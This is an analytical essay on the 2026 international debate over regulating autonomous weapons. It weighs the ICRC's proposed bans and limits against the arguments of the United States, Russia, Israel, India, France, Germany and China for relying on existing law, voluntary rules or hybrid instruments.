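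Governments agree much more easily on condemning terrorists than on who the terrorists are. India and Pakistan regularly accuse each other of supporting armed groups, but the accounts of Shah's speech contain no such accusation, and neither do the headlines and summaries of the Indian coverage.

### Agreement and division

All three states could accept the sentence "humans must remain in control of AI" because it leaves most of the difficult choices open. China and Pakistan also agreed that the UN should be central to governing new technology, but were less clear about which part of the UN should have that role.

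Geo News and The Express Tribune both report that Pakistan urged the Security Council to establish strict global guardrails. But Shah also said that states should discuss all the relevant issues in inclusive forums with universal participation, under the UN's auspices. The fifteen-member Council does not fit that description, and neither quite does the Geneva convention, which some states have not joined. The General Assembly does, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states as a Council decision can. Shah may have wanted the Council to encourage restraint while a larger body worked out the rules. If so, the opening sentences of the two reports give the Council a bigger role than he did.

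Fu wanted a framework with broad consensus. Consensus would make the rules more widely acceptable, but seeking it could give reluctant governments a way to delay them. Fu's approach also fits poorly with Spoljaric's warning to the Council that these capabilities could spread and become increasingly difficult to control if states waited.

Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013, and Shah did not withdraw that call in the reported remarks, so the lack of a reported position on a treaty should not be taken as opposition. Confidence-building measures are compatible with a treaty, since states can set up a hotline while they negotiate. Pakistan's term on the Council ends on 31 December 2026, along with those of Denmark, Greece, Panama and Somalia. After that, Pakistan could press for the nuclear rules it wants in the Council only as a guest without a vote, while China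 would keep its veto.

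## The case for a binding treaty

Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, told the Security Council on 24 November that people must keep control over how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology they use (ICRC, 2026). That principle also applies to the decision-support systems she warned about at the same meeting. The treaty the ICRC wants is narrower, covering only autonomous weapons and leaving some of them legal.

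The ICRC has called for binding rules since 2021, and it repeated the call in November in response to the Geneva conference's failure to launch negotiations (ICRC, 2026). Around 100 states had pushed for negotiations there. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had earlier counted more than 90 in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road*.

These states do not all want the same treaty. Austria was calling for a total ban in 2021, according to NDTV. At a UN meeting in May 2025, many states called for a treaty, and most of them wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems, Human Rights Watch (2025) reported. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, takes a position closer to the ICRC's. On 13 November he asked for bans on weapons that target people, by design or in practice, and on weapons whose users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control them, according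 to Global Issues.

Campaigners focus on human control and the killing of people. After the previous review conference, held in Geneva in 2021, the Stop Killer Robots coalition demanded a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and legal limits that would ensure "meaningful human control over the use of force". Richard Moyes, a campaigner quoted by coalition member Amnesty International UK, wanted governments to draw a moral and legal line "against the killing of people by machines".

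### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC (2026) sets out the most detailed version of the two-tier approach in a position paper on autonomous weapons and the law of war. This version would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest.

One ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The user would have to know, with reasonable certainty, what kinds of object could set off a strike, how the sensors work, what damage a strike would do and how the weapon might go wrong, but would not have to know which particular enemy tank will set one off.

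The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning, and some swarms, are likely to fail this test. Nearly all modern image recognition relies on machine learning, so the ban could reach much further than its wording suggests. The ICRC worries most about software that changes its behaviour after an attack begins. Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban also covers a model that engineers trained, froze and tested before the army received it.

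The other ban would cover weapons that target people directly. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and weapons whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings, such as a shape, heat signature or speed, that sets off an attack.

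This ban depends on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who is killed, so an autonomous missile that recognises tanks could remain legal even though it would probably kill the crew.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants these limits:

- Users could aim them only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A hotel where troops are sleeping would not qualify, because it is a military target only while they use it.
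- The weapon could operate only for a limited time and within a limited area.
- It could carry out only a limited number of attacks.
- Users could activate it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. Otherwise it would need an effective way to destroy or disable itself.

The limits on time and area matter because the user has to judge every possible strike before launch. She can plausibly do that if the weapon operates for ten minutes over open sea, but not if it operates for two days over a whole farming district, where too many people and vehicles could come and go.

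The requirement that no civilians be present is probably the hardest for armies to accept. It would keep autonomous weapons out of inhabited towns, including weapons that attack only tanks.

The draft before diplomats in Geneva was weaker. According to the ICRC, it banned weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it required human judgement and control as well as realistic testing. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, as earlier versions had. The ICRC said both gaps significantly undermined the text. It still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations in 2027, presumably because it expected to gain more by negotiating than by holding out for a better draft.

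### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

Navies already use automatic guns to shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they hit a ship. When the gun's radar detects a small object approaching very fast, the system tracks it and fires. A sailor who had to approve each burst might be too late.

Such a gun could satisfy the ICRC's proposal because incoming missiles are military by nature, the gun's range is short, and the crew can supervise and stop it. On the open ocean there are few civilians to hit. In a narrow strait beside an airport, the crew might have to keep the automatic mode off until they had warning of an attack, or accept more risk to the ship. The treaty would therefore let navies keep these guns but regulate how they use them.

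Suppose an army sends a drone over a trench at night to find people by their body heat and dive at them. There are no civilians for miles, the drone will fly for only five minutes, and an officer watching the video can stop the attack. The ICRC would still ban the drone because its target profile represents a person.

The truck from the earlier example, carrying either shells or flour, is a harder case because a drone that attacks trucks does not target people directly. But the ICRC points out that a target profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over would also match trucks full of fleeing civilians. Its proposal would rule out that drone but could allow one that recognises only armoured personnel carriers.

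The limit to military objects also closes a loophole. Soldiers often travel by motorcycle, so without the limit an army could program its drones to attack motorcycles and claim to have obeyed the ban on targeting people, even though every motorcycle they hit would have someone on it. The Geneva draft included neither the limit nor the ban.

### The judgements the law requires

The ICRC argues that the law of war places its duties on the humans who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that whether they may attack a particular person depends on context and can change within seconds. It says users of an autonomous weapon do not choose the person it strikes, and probably will not know who that will be, or where and when the strike will come. They therefore cannot judge whether the attack is lawful, and the ICRC thinks a profile of sensor readings cannot replace that judgement.

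Whether soldiers may attack a civilian stealing rifles from an army base depends on why he is taking them, though a camera would record much the same scene either way. He remains protected from attack if he wants to sell them for his own profit, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy.

Surrender is no easier to recognise. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to do it. Belgium, Cameroon and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may briefly move much like one lifting a rifle to fire. A wounded soldier may be unable to make any sign. A swarm that could not recognise such people might kill everyone in a position, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

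But people make these mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the *USS Vincennes*, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. American officials have suggested that autonomous weapons might be more precise than humans, NDTV reported in 2021. A drone can also wait to see whether a man is surrendering. A soldier who does so may die, but an army can replace a cheap drone.

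Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, answered this argument in an earlier Council debate on AI. According to the text of her speech in the ICRC's *UN Security Council*, promoters had once described chemical weapons as more benign than artillery and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets. She said that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. Her examples are a good reason to distrust such promises, but they don't show that a given drone would do worse than a given soldier. An army with very accurate weapons can still devastate a city if it chooses too many targets.

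The ICRC's own proposal contains a better reply. Simple target profiles are predictable, but they can't distinguish a surrendering soldier from a fighting one. A more complex AI model might be able to, but its user may not be able to predict what it will do in smoke or when the enemy uses decoys. Peacetime tests help less for these weapons than for cars or airliners because an enemy is trying to deceive the sensors.

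That reply depends on the state of the technology. If engineers built a weapon that recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do and behaved predictably under attack, much of the legal argument against it would no longer apply, and supporters of a ban would have to rely mainly on ethical arguments.

### Dignity

The ethical argument is that a decision to kill someone should come from a person who can grasp what a human life is worth, which a machine cannot do. This would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. According to Global Issues, Türk argued that machines do not understand the value of human life, and said that no machine should "decide whether a human being survives or dies". The ICRC (2022) objected that these weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes. On this view, the victim dies because his body matched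 a pattern, without anyone having considered whether he in particular should die.

In August, Spoljaric and António Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing, as quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

But ordinary weapons often kill in the same way. A gunner who shells a wood ten kilometres away never sees the people in it or thinks of them as individuals. It is hard to see why being killed by the shell would violate their dignity less than being killed by an autonomous drone. If the drone also killed fewer bystanders, a ban would protect some people's dignity, but other people would die as a result.

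Supporters can reply that the gunner, or the officer who gave the order, at least decided to fire at that wood at that moment. Either could have refused, or stopped after a report that refugees were sheltering there. The person who launches a drone to search for people has decided to kill whoever turns up. Anti-personnel mines work the same way, and most states have banned them. The difference is real but a matter of degree, since a soldier firing at shadows in a dark street also comes close to killing whoever turns up.

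The ICRC's proposal would let an autonomous weapon attack a tank with four people inside, but not four people in a trench. The ICRC can justify the difference on legal grounds, since a tank is much easier to identify than a combatant and a crew that wants to surrender can climb out. It can't easily justify it on grounds of dignity, because both groups have the same dignity. A case based entirely on dignity would probably support a wider ban than the ICRC proposes.

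### Who answers for the machine's choice

An autonomous drone could destroy an ambulance even though the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer all did their jobs with care. A war crime conviction generally requires proof that the accused meant to commit the crime or knew what would happen, and none of these people chose the ambulance. A court could punish the commander for something he did not foresee, or find nobody guilty. DW quoted Türk as saying that autonomous weapons "cannot become a license for atrocity crimes".

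Commanders already answer for weapons they do not fully control. An artillery officer can't call back a shell, and a missile can veer off course. Commanders also answer for other people's decisions. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can convict an officer who should have known that his troops were about to commit crimes and did nothing to stop them. The state is responsible as well, and may owe compensation even if no court convicts anyone.

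The ICRC largely agrees. It argues that an autonomous weapon does not decide to attack, because a human always decides to launch it and remains accountable. An earlier version of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), excluded the difficulty of holding users to account from its scope, along with ethics and the spread of the weapons. The ICRC's case for a treaty, the most detailed any organisation has made, therefore does not rest on a responsibility gap.

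A more modest version of the argument holds. It is fair to blame the artillery officer because he knows roughly where his shells can land, but much less fair to blame a commander for one of the hundreds of strikes a weapon might make over several days. The ICRC's limits on time, area and predictability would keep the possible results few enough for one person to answer for. A commander who launches a weapon he knows he can't predict is at fault for the launch itself, which the ICRC compares to firing blind.

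Even if everyone took care, an autonomous drone would sometimes hit an ambulance. That happens with ordinary weapons too, when a fin breaks or a map is out of date. Concern about responsibility is therefore a good argument for strict limits, but a rather weak one for banning a well-tested weapon.

### Cheap weapons in many hands

A small armed drone needs a motor, a battery, a camera, a chip and some explosive. If it also needs a pilot, the number of trained pilots limits how many drones an attacker can use at once. Software that finds targets removes that limit, and anyone who obtains a copy can install it on a thousand more drones. Türk warned that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC expects armed groups and criminal organisations to use them in violation of the law.

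Governments could also misuse autonomous weapons. The ICRC fears that police forces would adopt weapons built to target people on the battlefield. Human rights law generally allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that attacks anyone who fits a profile can't talk to a frightened man with a knife or wait for him to put it down.

However, a treaty would not bind an armed group with hobby drones and free image-recognition software. Governments can't realistically ban that software, because people also use it to count cattle and find lost hikers. A state that gave up autonomous weapons might even face an armed group that uses them.

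The ICRC answers that armed groups have acquired and modified other weapons in the past. They can build some weapons in a workshop, but large numbers of reliable ones usually come from factories and army depots, through sale, theft or capture. If states never produced weapons that find and attack people on their own, armed groups would have none to steal. A treaty would make attacks with such weapons fewer and less effective but would not prevent them, and most of the large producers would have to join.

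Supporters of a treaty fear that autonomous weapons will make war more likely. A government may be more willing to start a fight if it risks machines instead of soldiers, because fewer of its own people would die. Weapons that react within seconds could also turn a false alarm, like the stray drone in the earlier example, into an exchange of fire. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons.

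Missiles, bombers and remotely piloted drones also let governments fight at less risk to their own people. Keeping soldiers alive is good, and a country that can reliably shoot down an attack may be less likely to suffer one. The argument about false alarms is stronger because removing the person who might have waited is new. But it is a better argument for keeping a human in charge of weapons along a tense border than for banning autonomous weapons everywhere. For now, people can only guess how often autonomous weapons would start a war that would not have happened otherwise.

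### Why supporters want new law

The ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing law, which Russia and the United States say is enough. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons. A 1977 treaty on the law of war requires the states that joined it to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. But each government carries out its own review, and without a new treaty that sets out a common answer, two allies could test the same drone and one might approve it for use against trucks while the other rejected it.

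Some of the proposed rules would go further than existing law. No general rule now bans all autonomous weapons that target people, or limits other autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature. In the ICRC's view, a treaty without such additions risks only restating existing law. The ICRC also thinks clear rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns and legal risk. A company is more likely to leave out a feature that targets people if it knows its rivals can't offer it either.

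Supporters also want to act early. According to the ICRC, armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, and a ban would work best before that changes. It cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had used the weapons in battle. Governments find it easier to give up a weapon they have not yet bought and no general has come to depend on. But acting early means deciding before anyone knows whether autonomous weapons would kill more or fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

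## The case for existing law and voluntary rules

Since nobody knows whether autonomous weapons will kill more or fewer civilians than soldiers do, governments that oppose a treaty would rather not give the weapons up in advance. They prefer to apply existing law and add voluntary guidelines. At the Geneva conference in November, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding limits. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who also name Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey.

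India also resists a treaty, but these governments do not share one position. When the General Assembly adopted its resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Russia and India voted against it, Israel abstained and the United States voted in favour.

### Four governments and their reasons

The United States wants its commanders to decide how closely to supervise each weapon, but it does not object to every prohibition. In September 2026 its delegate in Geneva said that the draft before the experts dealt well with both prohibitions and regulation, according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. His main concern was that the text state existing law accurately. He pointed out that states belong to different treaties, so a sentence describing one country's duties could create new duties for another.

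In 2025 the United States and ten allies submitted their own draft articles, with prohibitions based on international humanitarian law. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists Latvia, which chaired the November debate in New York, among the sponsors. A 2023 version of the proposal would have prohibited autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians, though such attacks are already illegal. Human Rights Watch similarly complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the first five paragraphs on prohibitions in the Geneva draft largely repeat existing law.

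Russia is more concerned about who writes the rules. In a position paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) argues that standards for "responsible" use would let a group of leading countries act freely while holding others back. It rejects summits with limited membership and export controls that it considers discriminatory. It also wants to keep ethics and human rights law out of the discussion and let each state choose its own forms of human control. Russia does support talks within the CCW, to which Vorontsov (2025) declared its "unwavering commitment" in *Statement by Russia*. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia can block any rule it dislikes there.

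Israel has argued in Geneva for years that autonomous functions can help armies obey the law. It has also said that people exercise judgement when they design, test and program a weapon, as well as when they launch it. This view suits Israel, which has to intercept rockets within seconds, because an officer's approval of a missile defence system months before an attack would count as part of that human judgement.

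India has called a treaty premature and prefers to keep the subject in the CCW. It also worries that weapons rules could restrict its access to technology with civilian uses. This worry has a precedent, because Western governments limited India's access to nuclear and space technology for decades. India submitted its own working paper in 2025 instead of joining the American proposal.

### Law that covers every weapon

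All four governments say that humanitarian law already applies. The United States called this the "foundational premise" of the discussion in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva experts. Humanitarian law mostly regulates how people use weapons, whatever technology the weapons contain. An officer who releases a drone over a crowded market, knowing that it can't tell soldiers from civilians, breaks the law whether the drone uses AI or a simple heat sensor. General rules also remain applicable as technology changes, while a treaty written around the technology of 2026 might need revision before enough states had joined it.

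The best reply is that general duties do not specify how much control is enough. The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions. Suppose two officers use the same drone against military trucks. One limits it to twenty minutes over a closed road and watches the video, while the other lets it search for two days across a farming district. Both can say they did what was feasible, and no existing rule sets a limit on how long the drone may operate.

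Russia concedes much of this in its own paper, which calls a "unified and clear understanding" of how the law applies to military AI a necessary precondition for states to meet their obligations. Yet Russia leaves the forms of human control to each state, which makes a unified understanding unlikely. The possible methods it lists include limits on target types, duration, area and scale, as well as the ability to intervene and switch a weapon off. The ICRC proposes many of the same limits but wants states to be obliged to apply them.

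Some opponents also object that phrases such as "human control" do not appear in existing humanitarian law. According to a campaign group's account (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), Pakistan answered in March that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, rather than whether the wording is already in the law. That answer is reasonable if the aim is to make new law, but it does not help a diplomat instructed only to clarify existing law.

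Voluntary guidelines could fill in some of the detail. In 2019 the Geneva experts agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans cannot transfer responsibility for using a weapon to a machine. Governments can write such texts faster than treaties, and change them more easily as the technology develops. But governments can also ignore them more easily in a war, when they have the most to lose from restraint.

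### How a state reviews a new weapon

Opponents of a treaty say that governments must already check whether new weapons are legal before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Lawyers usually carry out the review with help from engineers, doctors and officers. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They may then approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions, such as using it only at sea.

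Article 36 does not explain how to do any of this, and it does not oblige a state to share the results. Russia's paper praises this flexibility, but it also means that other countries can't tell whether a review was careful or a formality. The United States, Israel and India have never joined the protocol, so of these four governments, only Russia has clearly accepted Article 36 as a treaty obligation. The Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Some lawyers think every state has a duty to review its weapons, but others dispute that.

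A review works best when the weapon stays the same afterwards. An artillery shell that passes in March will behave much the same in October, but software may change. Suppose reviewers approve a drone that recognises military trucks, and the enemy then covers its trucks with netting. Engineers retrain the model over a weekend and send it to 3,000 drones. The new version finds trucks under netting, but it also attacks hay carts under tarpaulins. Article 36 does not specify whether such an update creates a new weapon. If it does, lawyers may have to repeat the review every week. Otherwise, their original approval covers software that none of them has examined.

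Testing each version properly would take a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. A drone with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that test about 5 per cent of the time. An update can make the old results unreliable, and trials on a desert range are weak evidence of how a drone will perform in a foggy town.

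Weapons that keep learning after launch are even harder to review. Two drones that leave the factory with the same software may behave differently a month later, and reviewers have no final version to examine. A government could ban learning in the field, or approve a range of changes and require a new review for anything outside it.

The Geneva experts had begun to address the problem in their working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which says that states should review these weapons before deployment and, where applicable, throughout their life cycle. The draft also has a clause on modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. But it only encourages states to exchange their methods voluntarily.

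Even a perfect review can't settle whether a particular attack is lawful, which the commander still has to judge.

### The American rule on human judgment

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force with these weapons. It does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews when the need is urgent. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for retesting after changes to a system.

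The United States chose the word "appropriate" because it does not want one standard for every weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary by two outside researchers for the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, gives an example. A system that defends a base against incoming drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it attacks) used over a city. A rule strict enough for the munition might leave the base undefended.

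The rule's weakness is that an outsider can hardly ever show that an army has broken it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In Geneva in March, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, Varella writes. Good faith describes an officer's intentions, but an officer who means to be careful can still have only a few seconds for each target, which the Lieber Institute commentary says was a problem with Israeli targeting in Gaza.

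The directive apparently still stood in late 2026. The Arms Control Association treated it as current policy in its July issue, and that autumn's trade press reports on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare mention no change to it. But the directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then reached its own agreement. The reported terms, which Varella quotes, bar the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since the directive does not require a person to approve every attack, those terms may rule out less than they seem to.

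Congress could make the policy harder to change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write a more detailed version of the "appropriate levels" standard into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill would also require the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, though the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

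The draft weakens the claim that nobody can write general rules for such different weapons, because senators from both parties did so. The United States might still reject the same rules in a treaty, because Congress can amend its own law at any time without other countries' agreement.

### What the Autonomous Warfare Command is for

Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The Pentagon plans to have a first working version by 1 October 2027, and a new unified command needs a law from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Some news reports, including *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), described the command as already created. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command and plans to send President Trump its choice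 of commander by 7 January 2027. According to the team's memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Each service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to the Army's or the Navy's. He said Ukraine's experience showed the need for a system that adapts quickly. Under his plan, soldiers, engineers and companies would work together so that when a new jammer stops a unit's drones from working, the unit can soon get a modified model.

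The memo adds the goal of "winning the cost exchange". A military loses that exchange if it keeps firing million-dollar missiles at drones that cost a few thousand dollars, even if every missile hits.

Despite the command's name, its approved mission covers "unmanned capabilities", which include drones that a pilot steers by remote control. Its creation therefore does not prove that the United States has decided to let machines choose their targets on a large scale. The reported plans give it no special role in deciding how much human judgment a weapon needs. But it would put pressure on legal reviews, because a commander whose job is to change drones quickly has little reason to welcome a long review of each change. In June, Trump had already ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

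### Banning what nobody can define

Russia argues that states should not discuss prohibitions until they have agreed on basic terms, including "AI" itself. The definitions matter because a ban on every weapon that finds a target after launch might outlaw heat-seeking missiles that air forces have used for decades. If the ban covered only weapons with no human involvement at all, an army could escape it by having someone press a start button.

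Yet the Pentagon has used a definition since 2012, and it is close to the ICRC's. The Geneva draft also contains a description. Human Rights Watch thought it captured the general elements well but worried that the word "identify" might narrow it. An army could, for instance, claim that its drone falls outside the rules because analysts had identified the type of target beforehand.

Tan (2026) suggests in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need updating rather than replacing, but acknowledges that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Treaties can work despite some disagreement about borderline cases. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers toxic chemicals according to their intended use, because chlorine can clean drinking water as well as kill soldiers.

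Russia's condition also has a practical flaw. Russia wants states to agree on the terms by consensus, so any government that does not want a ban can withhold its agreement and then cite the lack of a definition as a reason not to negotiate.

### Precision and jamming

Several governments believe that autonomy in weapons could save civilians. In 2020 the United States told the experts in Geneva that an important task was to use the new technology for humanitarian benefit (*Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, 2020). Russia says in its paper that AI can improve accuracy, reduce human error and replace soldiers in dangerous places. Unlike soldiers, machines do not get tired or shoot out of grief for a friend.

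The evidence from current wars is disputed, and precision helps civilians only if the army wants to spare them. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) points out that Russian operators have used drones under close human control to hunt civilians in Ukraine. This undermines Russia's claim that its safeguards ensure lawful attacks, but it is a weaker argument against autonomy because a person was flying each drone.

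A better reply is that the software that recognises a truck can also show it to an operator and wait for approval. Advocates often compare an autonomous weapon with a soldier working unaided, but an army can get most of the gain in accuracy without letting the machine make the final choice, as long as the operator has time to respond and a connection to the weapon.

In Ukraine, operators often have no connection to their drones. They usually steer small drones by radio, and an enemy jammer can drown out the signal with noise on the same frequencies. Hills and buildings also block the signal when a drone flies low, so operators tend to lose the picture in the last few hundred metres before impact. A drone that can finish the attack by itself is more likely to hit the vehicle its operator chose and less likely to crash somewhere else.

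This is a strong argument for some autonomy, but a treaty need not forbid that kind. If the operator picks the vehicle and the drone only follows it, a person has chosen the target. Armies can also connect a drone to its operator with a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. Russia has used such drones widely since 2025. The cable adds weight, can snag on trees and limits the drone's range, so it does not solve the problem for long flights or large swarms. A treaty would hurt armies most where they want drones to search for new targets far beyond any reliable link, which is also where operators know least about who is on the ground.

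### Rules for those who obey

American delegates regularly argue that fixed standards of control would weaken their forces against enemies who face no such limits, according to the Lieber Institute. If one army's drones can attack at once while the other's must wait for approval over a jammed radio, the second army may lose the battle. A government that joined a ban would accept this risk for its own soldiers, and it could not easily check whether its enemy was keeping the same promise.

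Recent history gives the argument some support. In 2025, Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia, Finland and Poland all decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined the treaty, and thought they might need the mines. They had supported the ban while the danger seemed remote.

However, the same reasoning would apply to much of the law that opponents of a treaty call sufficient. Some armies shoot prisoners and shell hospitals, but the United States does not conclude that its own soldiers should be free to do so. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that if some states refuse to join a treaty, those that still value international law must go ahead without them to protect its basic norms.

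The comparison has limits, because an army rarely loses a battle by sparing prisoners but might lose one because its drones were slower. How much a state would give up depends on what the ban covers. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly would still let it use others against tanks, missiles and drones, while a ban on all autonomous weapons would leave it much more exposed to an enemy that cheats.

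## Positions between a treaty and no new rules

France and Germany want new rules on autonomous weapons but have left open how binding they should be. At the Geneva conference in November, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc, citing a Politico report. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that almost no army would want. Dozens of governments have also endorsed voluntary texts on military AI since 2023.

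### What France and Germany would accept

France and Germany have been looking for a compromise for years. In 2017 they together proposed a political declaration, a public promise without legal force. By September 2025 they had moved closer to the treaty's supporters. Both were among 42 states that called the Geneva draft ready for formal negotiations (Moyes, 2025, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*).

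The word "instrument" suits a country in the middle because it can mean either a treaty or a declaration. Germany's position would therefore not oblige states to do anything specific until governments chose between the two. If the instrument became a protocol to the CCW, a government that ratified it would have to write the rules into its military orders, and other parties could accuse it of a breach. If it became a declaration, the same government could drop the rules after an election without breaking any law.

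France's hybrid would settle more, though Stanciuc does not report which rules France would make binding. The CCW already contains a hybrid, Protocol V of 2003, which deals with shells and bombs that fail to explode. States that join must clear them from territory they control once the fighting ends. An annex adds voluntary good practices for making and storing munitions. The United States, Russia, China and India have all joined the protocol.

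A similar text on autonomous weapons might put the prohibitions and the duty of human control in the binding part and the testing methods in an annex. An army that used retrained drone software without testing it would then break the treaty only if the duty to retest were in the binding part. In the annex, retesting would be only a recommendation. Governments could therefore argue as much about where to put a rule as about its content.

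The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* includes a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, at which France wanted experts to look further at legal reviews of modified weapons, testing, accountability in practice, and limits on a weapon's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. France was willing to start negotiations but would also settle for another mandate that everyone could accept. Switzerland still wanted a binding instrument but would consider combining legally binding rules with political commitments. Singapore was more cautious, saying that a "premature" treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build these weapons stayed outside it.

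States can keep negotiations going by agreeing on the content first and the legal form later. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, advised states that want an instrument to build on the Geneva draft, whatever they think its legal status should be. Some governments found the draft easier to accept because it did not bind them. In the experts' last session, Denmark welcomed that the text did not use treaty language, and India asked for verbs that would not prejudge the kind of instrument, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Treaties usually use "shall", while declarations use "should". A government that accepted a sentence with "should" may well refuse it with "shall", so some of the agreement could be lost once negotiators choose the form.

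Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove this ambiguity. It asked for a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument and thought one year would be enough.

### China's five traits

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) also proposes a two-tier approach, with a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulation of "acceptable" ones. The paper lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons and adds that there may be others, but it proposes a legal ban only for weapons that have all five. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* also interprets the proposed ban as requiring all five.

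An army could use present-day technology to build a small attack drone that carries a few kilograms of explosive and has software that recognises soldiers in camera images. Engineers would train the software and then freeze it. The crew would send the drone to search a stretch of woodland for half an hour and attack any soldier it found. An operator could call it back as long as the radio link held.

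| Trait | Meaning in China's paper | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, because the operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No, while the link holds |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, because it looks for soldiers |
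| Evolution | It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software is frozen |

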